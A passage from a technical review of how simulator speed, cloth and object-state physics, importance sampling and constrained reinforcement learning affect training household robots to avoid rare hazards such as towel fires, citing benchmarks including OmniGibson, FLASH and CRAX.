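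Much of the time spent on object states probably comes from the software rather than the physics. Updating 621 temperatures takes very little arithmetic. It takes more computation to find which objects are near, above or touching one another, which the program does partly by sending out rays from each object and listing what they hit. The large home has 7.7 times as many objects as the small one, and its object states take almost five times as long to simulate. Li and colleagues say they are working on more efficient state updates. A developer interested in stove fires could also track temperature only for the objects near the stove.

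Stanford's example program for running a household task turns on object states, which slow the simulation less, and turns off GPU physics, which slows it more. Since the speed test, OmniGibson has added parallel environments for reinforcement learning in version 1.1.0, according to Stanford's *Releases* page. These should use a GPU more efficiently than the single copy that Li and colleagues measured.

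### Moving the same homes into a faster simulator

Filling a home with ordinary rigid objects can also remove much of a fast simulator's advantage. In *BEHAVIOR in Habitat 2.0*, Liu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2022) moved furnished homes from iGibson 2.0, OmniGibson's predecessor, into Habitat 2.0 and compared the two simulators' speeds. With 64 processes on eight GPUs, Habitat ran one of the homes 10.4 times as fast as iGibson. After the team added more objects, Habitat was 1.25 times as fast on the same hardware, 1.5 times as fast with 16 processes on one GPU, and 0.94 times as fast with a single process.

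The team doesn't explain the drop, but both simulators use the same physics engine, Bullet, so a likely reason is that physics takes up more of each step as a home fills with objects. Suppose that physics takes a time $p$ in either simulator, and that everything else takes $a$ in iGibson and a shorter time $b$ in Habitat. Habitat's advantage is then

$$\frac{p + a}{p + b},$$

which gets closer to 1 as $p$ grows. Faster rendering saves a lot of time in a nearly empty room and very little in a crowded kitchen, where most of the work is checking which objects touch.

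The comparison measures only how fast the simulators handle rigid objects. The team transferred 45 of iGibson's 100 activities, all of which depend only on where objects are, such as whether a cup is on a table or inside a cabinet. The other 55 need states such as burnt or sliced, which the Habitat version didn't track. Adding those states would have slowed Habitat too, so it may not keep its tenfold lead in a cluttered kitchen with a hot stove.

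### Faster and more accurate cloth

Several research groups have built new cloth solvers for GPUs. In *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested their solver, GarmentDynamics, against Isaac Sim, PyBullet and MuJoCo on pieces of cloth with 5,000 to 40,000 vertices, the points that define the surface. Across these sizes, GarmentDynamics was three to seven times as fast as Isaac Sim, which took 26.6 milliseconds per step at 40,000 vertices. GarmentDynamics was also 16 times as fast as PyBullet at 40,000 vertices and about 65 times as fast as MuJoCo at 20,000. MuJoCo failed completely at 40,000.

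Isaac Sim simulates cloth with position-based dynamics, which Hu and colleagues describe as simple and robust but less accurate, especially for detailed cloth. GarmentDynamics instead uses implicit integration, which computes the positions at the end of the step that best balance the cloth's inertia against the energy needed to stretch and bend it. This requires solving a large system of equations for all the vertices together, which used to be slow. The new solver is faster because it divides the equations into small blocks that a GPU can process in parallel and uses the GPU's ray-tracing hardware to detect collisions.

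Hu and colleagues recorded two robot arms lifting, flinging and folding real clothes, then repeated the movements in simulation. In the lifting test, they first moved the held points of the cloth directly, without simulating a gripper. The average distance between the real and simulated cloth was 2.4 centimetres for GarmentDynamics, 3.9 for PyBullet and 4.0 for Isaac Sim. When a simulated gripper had to hold the cloth, the errors rose to 4.1, 19.9 and 13.4 centimetres. The older engines were therefore especially poor at simulating contact between gripper and cloth, which a robot needs to get right when it moves a towel away from a stove. GarmentDynamics was also faster than the other two, so a better algorithm can sometimes improve both speed and fidelity. However, Hu and colleagues developed GarmentDynamics themselves, and an independent test would be more convincing.

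In a comparison of cloth solvers, the fastest was not the most accurate. *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulators to plan how a robot should fold a towel. The planner tried many slightly different movements in parallel, each on its own simulated copy of the towel, and combined them, giving the best ones the most weight. The towel was 30 centimetres square and had only 464 vertices. All the tests ran on one RTX 4090 GPU, and each step covered 1/100 of a second.

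| Simulator | Time per step, 64 towels | Time per step, 512 towels | Towel steps per second, 512 towels | Successful folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 41.0 ms | 232.8 ms | about 2,200 | 35–60% |
| Isaac Sim | 11.7 ms | 80.7 ms | about 6,300 | 45–60% |
| FLASH | 19.4 ms | 137.3 ms | about 3,700 | 95–100% |

A fold counted as successful if the corner the robot moved ended up within 5 centimetres of its target. The average error was about 2 centimetres or less with FLASH, and between about 6 and 13 centimetres with Newton and Isaac Sim. An error of that size could put a towel on a burner instead of beside it. A fourth simulator, Genesis, never produced a usable fold, because friction did not hold the towel against the table as the robot dragged it.

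The more accurate solver also worked better on a real robot. With FLASH as the planner's simulator, the robot folded the towel in 9 of 10 trials with one arm and 8 of 10 with two. With the faster Isaac Sim, it succeeded in 5 of 10 and 4 of 10. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but Isaac Sim did worse in both tasks.

Several of the researchers also helped develop FLASH. They adjusted the cloth settings for each simulator, but Newton ran only one round of corrections per step, compared with 8 for FLASH and 16 for Isaac Sim. The solvers use different kinds of correction, so these counts aren't directly comparable. Still, Newton might have folded the towel better with more rounds, though each step would have taken even longer.

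### Why more copies help less with cloth

In these tests, increasing the number of towels from 64 to 512 raised throughput by only 13% in FLASH, from about 3,300 to 3,700 towel steps per second, and by 16% in Isaac Sim. Each towel has hundreds of vertices that move separately, so the GPU already has to calculate almost 30,000 points for 64 towels. Once the GPU is fully occupied, adding towels mostly makes each step take longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that soft materials are far harder to run in parallel than rigid ones.

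FLASH simulated at most about 37 seconds of towel movement per real second. Habitat 2.0 managed 55 for a robot at a fridge in a furnished apartment, with cameras and on an older GPU. Simulating a single small towel can therefore take more computation than simulating a whole apartment of rigid objects. Finer cloth takes even more. When Liu and colleagues replaced the towel with a pair of shorts that had 2.5 times as many vertices, the planning time for each movement rose from 0.97 to 2.55 seconds.

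Even so, FLASH's results suggest that a simulator built around batched cloth could simulate a towel at the stove in much less computing time than OmniGibson's test implies. With 64 towels in FLASH, each takes about half a millisecond for every 1/60 of a second of simulated time, compared with 24 milliseconds for fluids and cloth in OmniGibson's smaller home. The two figures come from different GPUs, and FLASH had no fluids, furniture or camera images to process, but the difference is almost fiftyfold.

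General-purpose robot simulators have only partly made this change. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Simulation Performance and Tuning* guide still lists PhysX as the default engine when Isaac Lab runs with Isaac Sim, and Newton as an alternative with its own solver settings. Newton combines several solvers. One of them, MuJoCo Warp, is a GPU version of MuJoCo that handles rigid bodies. The towel test used a separate solver for cloth. Hu and colleagues tested the original MuJoCo, so its poor result with large pieces of cloth is weak evidence of how fast MuJoCo Warp would be.

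Progress on cloth doesn't necessarily carry over to water. Neither comparison included a liquid, and Hu and colleagues leave wet fabric to future work. ManiSkill3 doesn't run flowing water in batches either. For a robot that might slip on a spill, a patch of floor with lower friction is likely to remain the computationally practical choice, although the patch can't spread, drip off the counter or soak into the towel.

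## How many encounters with a rare hazard training needs, and how to get them

A simulator that models cloth and heat can simulate a towel catching fire, but at a few dozen steps per second it may take years to produce enough fires for a robot to learn from. A designer can reduce this time by making the simulator faster or by making fires more common in training than in a real kitchen. The second method can cut the number of steps by a factor of 10,000, but the designer must afterwards correct for the changed frequency of fires.

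### Counting encounters

Suppose a hazard occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes. In $N$ episodes, the robot meets it $Np$ times on average. If an episode has $L$ steps, the number of steps $S$ that gives an expected $E$ encounters is

$$S = \frac{E\,L}{p}.$$

If a towel fire happens in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, and each episode has 500 steps, it therefore takes 10 million episodes, or 5 billion steps, for the fire to occur 100 times. The table shows how long this takes at 24, 1,200 and 1 million steps per second (SPS). The first is OmniGibson's speed in its smaller test home with every feature on, and the second is about the speed of Habitat 2.0 with one idle robot. The time spent on learning would be extra.

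| Hazard occurs in | Steps for 100 encounters | 24 SPS | 1,200 SPS | 1 million SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 episodes | 50 million | 24 days | 12 hours | 50 seconds |
| 1 of 100,000 episodes | 5 billion | 6.6 years | 48 days | 83 minutes |
| 1 of 1 million episodes | 50 billion | 66 years | 1.3 years | 14 hours |

Episode length matters as much as rarity. The wait for HomeLoop's pan fire lasts 10,200 steps at OmniGibson's step length, and episodes that long would increase the 6.6 years to about 135.

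The target of 100 encounters comes from the error in an estimated hazard rate. If the algorithm estimates $p$ by dividing the number of fires by the number of episodes, the typical error relative to $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}.$$

With one expected encounter, there is a 37% chance that the hazard never appears. With 100, an estimate of its probability is off by about 10%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of encounters, so reducing it to 1% takes 10,000. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to a failure with a probability of one in a billion, for which an error of 10% requires 100 billion episodes.

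A robot may need fewer than 100 fires to learn to keep towels off burners, or many more if the fires start in very different ways. It can also learn from near misses. Temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, estimates the value of each state partly from the estimate for the state that follows it. Once the algorithm has a low value estimate for a towel hanging over a lit burner, it can learn from an episode in which the towel hangs there and doesn't burn. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, for systems with a finite number of states, one version of the technique needs far less data than counting outcomes to reach a given relative accuracy. The number of encounters is therefore a rough guide, most reliable for methods that learn from whole episodes.

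### Encounters become rarer as the robot improves

The hazard rate depends on the robot as well as the kitchen. If training makes towel fires ten times rarer, the robot moves from the second row of the table to the third. The same 5 billion steps then contain about ten fires instead of 100. This raises the relative error of the estimated rate from 10% to 32%, so progress gets harder to measure as the policy gets safer.

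The learned avoidance may also be hard to maintain. If each policy update uses thirty episodes, as in Safety Gym, and a fire occurs in 1 of 100,000 episodes, only about one update in 3,300 would include a fire. Nothing in the other updates would stop the policy from drifting back towards a quicker route that carries the towel over the stove.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the rarity of hazards as a problem for learning as well as testing. The data needed often grows sharply as events become rarer, and with so few events it is hard to tell how a change in the policy affects safety.

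### When more steps stop helping

A formula for the hazard rate shows when simulator error starts to outweigh sampling error. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the rate in a real kitchen, $p_{\text{sim}}$ the rate in the simulator, and $\hat{p}$ the estimate after $N$ simulated episodes. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - p_{\text{real}})^2\right] = (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})^2 + \frac{p_{\text{sim}}(1 - p_{\text{sim}})}{N}.$$

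Only the second term contains $N$. For a rare hazard, the two terms are equal when the expected number of simulated encounters is about

$$E = \left(\frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}}\right)^2.$$

If the simulated rate is 10% too low, random sampling error falls to the size of the simulator's error after 81 encounters. If simplified contact makes the robot drop towels half as often as it would in reality, this happens after just one. With more encounters than that, most of the error comes from the simulator, so improving the physics will improve the estimate of the real rate more than running more simulations. A million steps per second is therefore most useful for measuring a hazard whose rate the simulator already gets nearly right.

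Training can tolerate more simulator error than measuring risk can. To choose between two routes across the kitchen, the robot only needs to rank them by expected harm. If the simulator underestimates the fire risk by half on both routes, it still ranks the safer one correctly. An error matters more when it affects the routes differently, as when the simulator models the open burner but ignores heat from the oven door.

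In the limiting case, a towel that can't burn in the simulator has $p_{\text{sim}} = 0$, so the error equals $p_{\text{real}}$ after any number of episodes. Running 10 million episodes without a fire would show with 95% confidence that the simulator's fire rate is below about 3 in 10 million, but that bound doesn't apply to the real kitchen. A developer can add a rule that towels near lit burners sometimes ignite, but the rate has to come from outside the simulation, such as from fire statistics or laboratory tests.

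### Making the hazard more common

Importance sampling is a way to make rare events frequent in a simulation and still estimate how much they matter at their natural rate. The designer usually can't order a fire directly but can change how often its cause occurs. Suppose a resident leaves a burner on in 1 of 50,000 episodes and the robot then puts the towel on it half the time. That gives the towel fire in 1 of 100,000 episodes. The method has four steps:

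1. The designer chooses a higher probability for the cause, say a burner left on in 1 of 5 episodes.
2. The robot runs 1,000 episodes. The burner is on in about 200 of them, and the towel catches fire in about 100.
3. The algorithm gives each episode a weight, its natural probability divided by its probability in training. An episode with the burner on gets a weight of $(1/50{,}000)/(1/5) = 1/10{,}000$. One with the burner off gets $(49{,}999/50{,}000)/(4/5)$, or about 1.25.
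4. The algorithm multiplies each episode's cost by its weight and averages the results. The 100 fires contribute $100 \times 1/10{,}000 = 0.01$, and dividing by 1,000 episodes gives 1 in 100,000, the natural rate.

In general, if $x$ is an episode, $c(x)$ its cost, $p(x)$ its natural probability and $q(x)$ its probability in training, the estimate is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c(x_i).$$

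The weighted estimate is correct on average because an episode with natural probability $p$ appears in training with probability $q$ and is weighted by $p/q$, so the $q$ cancels. This only works if every harmful episode that can happen naturally can also happen in training.

With the boosted hazard, 100 fires take about 500,000 steps instead of 5 billion. At 24 SPS that is under six hours instead of 6.6 years, so a slow simulator with the boosted hazard produces 100 fires long before a simulator running at 1,200 SPS with the natural rate. The sampling error of the estimated rate is still just under 10%. Fires still become rarer as the robot learns to avoid them, but this matters less. If the robot comes to put the towel on the lit burner in only one out of twenty cases, 100 fires take about 58 hours at 24 SPS, and the robot still encounters the lit burner in one in five episodes.

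Each fire is weighted to count for one ten-thousandth of its cost, so its average influence on the policy is the same as at the natural rate, and the robot becomes no more careful than the costs justify. The influence arrives as steady, small corrections instead of one enormous correction about every 24 days at 24 SPS. A fire that is too rare at its natural rate for a cost limit to prevent therefore still needs a higher cost or its own limit.

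### How far to raise the rate

If a designer turns the burner on in almost every episode, training produces a lot of data about fires and little about clearing tables. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, let the algorithm find the balance. They consider events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. The algorithm needs the event's true probability and a way to change it in the simulator, but it doesn't need a model of how the rest of the simulator works.

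At first, it makes the rare event happen at half of all steps. For each state, it keeps a running estimate $T$ of how much the rare event contributes to the expected future reward, and an estimate $U$ of how much everything else contributes. It then sets the simulated probability of the event to

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{|T|}{|T| + |U|},$$

with limits that keep it away from 0 and 1. A hazard that accounts for most of the expected loss therefore gets most of the samples.

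Frank and colleagues compared the method with ordinary temporal-difference learning on small random problems in which a rare event occurred in 1 of every 1,000 transitions. The ordinary method had the larger error even when it was given 2,300 steps for each step of theirs. Their second test was a telecommunications network linking ten cities with no spare links, so any broken link cut it in two. Each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised this rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. The ordinary method's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

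Both experiments test a fixed policy. The algorithm estimated how much a network without spare links would lose, but it didn't learn to build a better one. The assumption that the agent can't influence the wind also limits the method's use in a kitchen. A similar assumption holds for a burner that a resident leaves on, but not for a glass that the robot knocks over with its elbow. A designer could still place glasses near the edge of the counter more often and weight those episodes to correct for the added frequency.

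### Leaving out the weights

Without the weights, the algorithm learns as if one episode in ten ended in a fire in real kitchens too. Suppose the short route past the stove earns the robot one extra point and a fire loses it 10,000 points. At the natural rate, the expected loss from fires is $10{,}000 \times 1/100{,}000 = 0.1$ points, so the short route is worth taking. At the training rate, the expected loss appears to be 1,000 points, so the robot becomes over-cautious and learns to stay away from the stove. Adding more steps would only make it avoid the stove more consistently.

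How much harm this does depends on what the robot can perceive. If the cameras show whether the burner is on, the robot can learn a separate rule for each case. With the burner on, half the attempts end in a fire at either rate, so the expected loss is 5,000 points with or without weights. With the burner off, there is no loss. The robot therefore learns to avoid lit burners and ignore cold ones, even though it saw far too many lit ones in training. It becomes over-cautious when the policy cannot distinguish harmless kitchens from dangerous ones, for example because the stove knob takes up only two or three pixels of the image. Better rendering can therefore reduce over-caution without changing the physics. The same question arises for SafeVLA, a safety-training method that puts simulated robots in deliberately hazardous scenes.

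### When a few episodes outweigh all the others

In the towel example, one decision at the start of the episode determines the weight. If the designer changes probabilities at every step, the weight is a product,

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

and it can become extreme. A factor of 2 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about $10^{30}$. One episode with such a weight can outweigh thousands of others, so the estimate depends on whether that episode happened to occur.

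*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) shows how badly a crash probability can be estimated even when the simulations produce many crashes. A simulated car follows another at 70 km/h, and the car in front brakes suddenly. The following car brakes when its obstacle detector reports a vehicle within 10 metres, so a crash takes a long run of missed detections. There were no crashes in 10,000 ordinary simulations. Innes and Ramamoorthy then gave the detector a 50% chance of missing the car in front at each step. This produced 77 crashes in 100 runs, but the weighted estimate of the crash probability was about $3 \times 10^{-48}$. A more selective method produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, 33 orders of magnitude higher.

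The first method failed because it added misses everywhere, including at distances where a miss does no harm. Its crashes were so unlikely under the real detector that the algorithm could learn almost nothing from them about how a real crash would happen. The selective method learned over ten rounds to leave the detector alone at safe distances and to lower the detection rate gradually as the cars came close. When it adjusted its sampling between rounds, it raised the weights to the power 0.1, which brings large and small weights closer together, but it used the full weights for the final estimate. Someone training a kitchen robot could apply the same principle by disturbing the robot's grip only when it carries something over the stove.

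No one knows the true crash probability in this experiment, because ordinary simulation would take far too long to measure it. The estimate also depends heavily on a model of the detector. Instead of rendering images, Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a small neural network to predict how often the detector misses a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position, orientation and how much of it is hidden. They acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections matter too. If fog made the detector miss every frame for a second, a crash would be far more likely than a model that treats misses in different frames as independent would suggest. Importance sampling reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the detector model.

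### Searching for hazards nobody listed

In the example so far, the designer knew that the lit burner was dangerous. A robot may also cause accidents that no one anticipated, and an algorithm can search for these by treating the environment as an opponent. The opponent controls whatever is uncertain in the simulation, such as where a resident walks or how strongly the arm trembles, and learns which combinations lead to harm.

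Many such methods stop once they find a way for the robot to fail. That helps with debugging but doesn't show how likely the failure is. The ideal opponent for estimating the failure rate would produce only failures, with each kind in proportion to its natural probability. Building it directly would require already knowing the failure rate, but an algorithm can approach this ideal step by step.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, do this with a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation. It learns $v(s)$, the probability that an episode now in state $s$ will end in failure. When an action $a$ by the environment leads from $s$ to $s'$, the method changes that action's probability to roughly

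$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the natural probability. Actions that make failure more likely become more common, and weights correct for the change. If the towel is twice as likely to burn after a resident bumps the robot's arm, bumps become twice as common in training.

In a small gridworld where the agent failed in about 4 of 1,000 episodes, the method needed 552 episodes to estimate the failure rate, compared with about 19,300 for ordinary sampling. In a harder test, a car turning left across another car's path crashed in 1.7 of every million episodes. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.76 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Xu and colleagues report that their method converged within about 1,000 episodes, and by then three quarters of its simulated episodes ended in a crash.

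The estimates varied widely across five runs, averaging 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, which is larger than the true rate. Importance sampling found the right order of magnitude with very little data. That would be enough to rule out a robot that starts fires every week, but not to certify one against a strict limit. For a simulated lunar lander that failed in 1.3 of 1,000 episodes, ordinary sampling had a third of the reported error of importance sampling. Importance sampling helps mainly when failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to count.

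In the 1.7-in-a-million test, the method also needed help finding crashes to learn from, so the search started with a version of the other driver whose behaviour varied more than normal. A search that starts from ordinary kitchens might never get close enough to a fire to guide the rest of the search.

An opponent that finds one way to cause a failure may also keep using it. In the same driving tests, a competing search method produced crashes more often than Accelerated Policy Evaluation did, yet its estimate of the crash rate was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it explored only some of the ways to crash. Corso and colleagues show the effect more clearly with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and it falls in about 2 of 100,000 episodes. A search with a single opponent usually found only one side and underestimated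 the rate by about half. When two opponents were used, each specialised in one side, and the average error dropped to 10%. Ordinary sampling had an average error of about 100%, roughly as expected when 50,000 episodes contain about one fall.

Many more than two things can go wrong in a kitchen. A search that concentrates on towels may miss a pan boiling dry, and the resulting estimate would look precise despite leaving out that hazard. Corso and colleagues found in early trials that their methods failed when the opponent had many variables to control, so a search over every object in a furnished home would probably need human guidance.

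Flaws in the simulator also matter more when training searches for failures. An opponent that looks for any route to an accident may find one that exists only in the simulator, such as a glass that passes halfway through the counter and shoots out. A robot trained against such accidents learns to avoid something that can't happen. Fast simulators with simplified collision shapes may be especially prone to this, so it makes sense to check the failures by replaying them in a slower, more accurate simulator.

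### From testing a policy to training one

Training is harder than testing because the policy keeps changing, and the chance of failure in each state changes with it. Xu and colleagues leave training to future work. They expect it to need a contest between a robot that learns to avoid failures and an opponent that learns to cause them.

Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, train a policy, though for computer networks rather than robots. A mobile user's computing jobs run on a nearby server, and the algorithm decides where to run them as the user moves. It can also keep a backup on another server, which costs storage but prevents a large loss if the first server fails. Servers fail at 1% of steps. The algorithm, ImRE, combines the adaptive failure rate of Frank and colleagues with Q-learning, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It changes the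 estimate in proportion to

$$w\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right) - Q(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $b$ any action available there and $\gamma$ a discount on future rewards. The weight $w$ is the only difference from ordinary Q-learning. Siew and colleagues prove that the version with a separate entry for each state and action converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. This matters for over-caution, because it means that the extra failures in training don't bias the final policy.

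When tested with failures at the natural rate, ImRE's finished policy had a lower average cost than ordinary Q-learning's and a much lower cost during failures. It incurred higher storage costs when nothing went wrong, much as a careful robot might spend a few seconds checking the stove. In a separate test with nine servers, a variant of ImRE for larger problems learned that a backup on the same server, which fails together with the original, is worse than none. In one state, it valued a backup on a different server at about −15, no backup at −75, and a backup on the same server at −81.

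The comparison probably overstates ImRE's advantage. At a failure rate of 1%, ordinary Q-learning encounters a failure every hundred steps on average, which is much more often than a towel fire would occur. Siew and colleagues say that the ordinary methods learned policies little better than random and kept moving jobs around needlessly. One of these methods trained without any failures, so the rarity of failures can't explain its poor performance in normal operation. Longer or better-tuned training might have closed part of the gap.

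Dense reinforcement learning addresses a different problem caused by rarity. Even in an episode that ends in an accident, most steps have nothing to do with the accident. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) use this technique to train the simulated drivers that surround and test a self-driving car, whose own policy stays fixed. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the networks that choose the drivers' manoeuvres learn only from safety-critical data, so the car meets dangerous situations sooner.

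*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which builds on this work, describes a version of the procedure in which episodes begin in critical states. The algorithm then deletes the uncritical steps from each recorded episode, joins the remaining ones and passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened chain. If the towel is near the stove in only ten of an episode's 500 steps, the algorithm learns from those ten, and the penalty for the fire reaches the decisive movement after a few updates instead of hundreds. Deleting steps reduces learning effort but not simulation time, since the simulator has already computed them. Starting in a critical state reduces both, which is especially valuable at 24 SPS.

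Feng's team reported that the original method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as ordinary simulated driving. They also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to simulate the surrounding traffic. Because the car's physics were real, the simulator only had to model the other drivers accurately. A household version could put a real robot in an empty test kitchen and simulate a resident reaching across it.

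Later work has begun to apply adversarial methods to the driving policy itself. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which cites dense reinforcement learning, aims to keep policies robust in rare situations. For a household robot, this approach would need an opponent that keeps finding new ways to start a fire as the robot learns to prevent the old ones, and a simulator in which those fires can start.

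## What safe reinforcement learning gains and loses at high throughput

Safety experiments that used to take months can be finished in days with a fast simulator. The speed also changes the data the algorithm learns from. The fastest setups update the policy after a few steps from each of thousands of copies of the simulation, while the safety limit applies to a whole episode. Researchers have found workable ways to handle this mismatch for frequent hazards. But when a hazard occurs once in a million steps, most updates still include no example of it.

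### Adjusting the weight on cost

An algorithm that trades reward against penalties needs a weight, which sets how much reward one unit of penalty cancels. If the weight is fixed, the designer has to guess it. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with a fixed penalty for falling. Training on flat ground took 250 million steps and about 11 minutes on one consumer GPU. They trained another version on slopes and tested it on a real incline, where it crossed in some trials and stopped halfway in others. They suggest that it may have learned in simulation to avoid the penalty by stopping, which would be a mild case of over-caution.

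A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the weight, also known as the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch, the algorithm compares the measured cost per episode, $\hat{C}$, with the limit $d$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,\frac{\hat{C} - d}{T}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\eta$ is 3 and $d$ is 25. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the measured cost is 45, the weight rises by 0.06, and after ten such updates it is 0.6. At that weight, if each dish in the sink earns one point and each step touching a hot pan adds one unit of cost, the robot will touch the pan for one step to get a dish into the sink, but not for two.

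The weight adjusts late because it keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit, and by then it may be so high that the robot becomes much more careful than the limit requires. Ji and colleagues found that the cost swung further above and below the limit with the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, than with a method that directly restricts the predicted cost of each update. Adding a PID controller, which responds to the current excess and its trend as well as to the accumulated excess, reduced the swings.

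### Two weeks instead of a year

CRAX runs on MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics engine for GPUs and similar chips. It has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In three of them, a robot drives to goals, circles a point or pushes a block while avoiding danger zones. In four others, a robot must walk below a speed limit, under a low ceiling, between danger zones or with certain feet off the ground. In the last, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target without crossing a danger zone.

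On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second (SPS), depending on the task, while CRAX reached about 340,000 SPS with a humanoid and about 1 million with two simpler robots. Each step simulates 0.008 seconds for the simplest robot, so 1 million SPS gives more than two hours of simulated time per real second. Safety-Gymnasium was faster than CRAX when only a few copies ran at once, but it ran out of memory beyond 256 copies.

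Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO, which ignores safety constraints, for 500 million steps per run. The whole evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate it would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

The extra runs made the results more reliable. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two random seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the result looked more certain after three runs than after twenty. Published comparisons that use only three seeds may therefore be less reliable than they look.

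Fast runs also allow more tuning. On the block-pushing task, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned a reward of about 25 with its usual settings, half as much as a rival method called FOCOPS. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much each update could change the policy, its reward rose to 81 and it overtook FOCOPS. This setting has nothing to do with safety, so a team that could run only one configuration could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the safety methods.

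### What speed did not solve

No method was best in all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. P3O earned the highest reward within the cost limit in eight, and FOCOPS did so in six. At the easiest level, FOCOPS earned more than twice the reward of Lagrangian PPO at pushing a block, but less than a tenth as much at making a humanoid walk within a speed limit. Ordinary PPO came first in two combinations because its fastest behaviour happened to keep its cost below the limit of 25.

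Lagrangian PPO stayed within the cost limit most often, in 96% of the combinations, but its reward was often low. On the hardest version of the driving task, it earned a reward of 7 with a cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56 with a cost of 23.5. On the hardest version of the task with raised feet, all the methods that stayed within the limit earned almost no reward, and their robots counted as safe under the benchmark even though they hardly walked.

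The pass mark also exaggerates small differences. PPO with a PID controller failed four of the eight tasks at the second level, but its costs on those four were between 25.2 and 26.5.

The methods did much worse when learning from images. Tomilin and colleagues gave four of them 64×64 colour images in place of distance readings and joint positions. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy. Ordinary PPO, which has no cost limit, also failed on these tasks, so the limit was not the main obstacle. On the other three, rewards were lower and the safe methods had more trouble staying within the limit. A household robot has to recognise a lit burner from images, and these results suggest that simpler training, even at a million steps per second, won't teach it to do that.

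MJX also lacks some features of the original MuJoCo, including certain types of collision between rigid bodies. Tomilin and colleagues don't name the missing types but say that their absence restricts the scenarios CRAX can contain. Anyone adding a glass, a pan and a cluttered counter would first have to check that the engine can handle contact between their shapes. As in Safety Gym, some of CRAX's hazards are only marked areas, and in the pushing task the block passes through them.

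### Ten steps from a thousand-step episode

GPU-parallel training with a cost limit is older than CRAX. Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, an extension of Isaac Gym, assigns parts of robotic hands to separate, cooperating learning agents. In the task used by *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two hands turn two objects towards target positions, and the agents incur a cost when one finger moves beyond its permitted range. In similar tasks by Ji and colleagues, a finger joint that can move 20 degrees to either side is allowed to move only 10. Simulating these hazards doesn't require accurate models of heat or fluids, and a robot that explores at random probably meets them often.

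Episodes in such tasks are also short, which Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, give as one reason why researchers had not studied a problem that appears in longer episodes. In their main setup, 2,000 copies each run for ten steps between updates, so a 1,000-step episode spans 100 updates. If all the copies start together and none ends early, the algorithm receives new costs for complete episodes only once every 100 updates and reuses the last figure in between.

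That figure is out of date because 100 successive policies contributed to it. Suppose it is 45. With the CRAX settings, the weight on cost would rise by 0.06 at each of the next 100 updates and reach 6, even if the robot had become safe after the first ten. Touching the pan for one step would then cancel six dishes' worth of reward, and the robot would probably stay away from the stove. The next figure would be very low, and the weight would fall for the next 100 updates.

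The algorithm could avoid waiting for complete episodes by comparing the average cost per step with a per-step limit. However, when the copies run in sync, each batch contains the same ten steps of the episode from every copy. If the robot passes the stove only between steps 600 and 610, one batch in 100 includes the stove, and the other 99 make the policy look perfectly safe.

### Staggered resets and a safety margin

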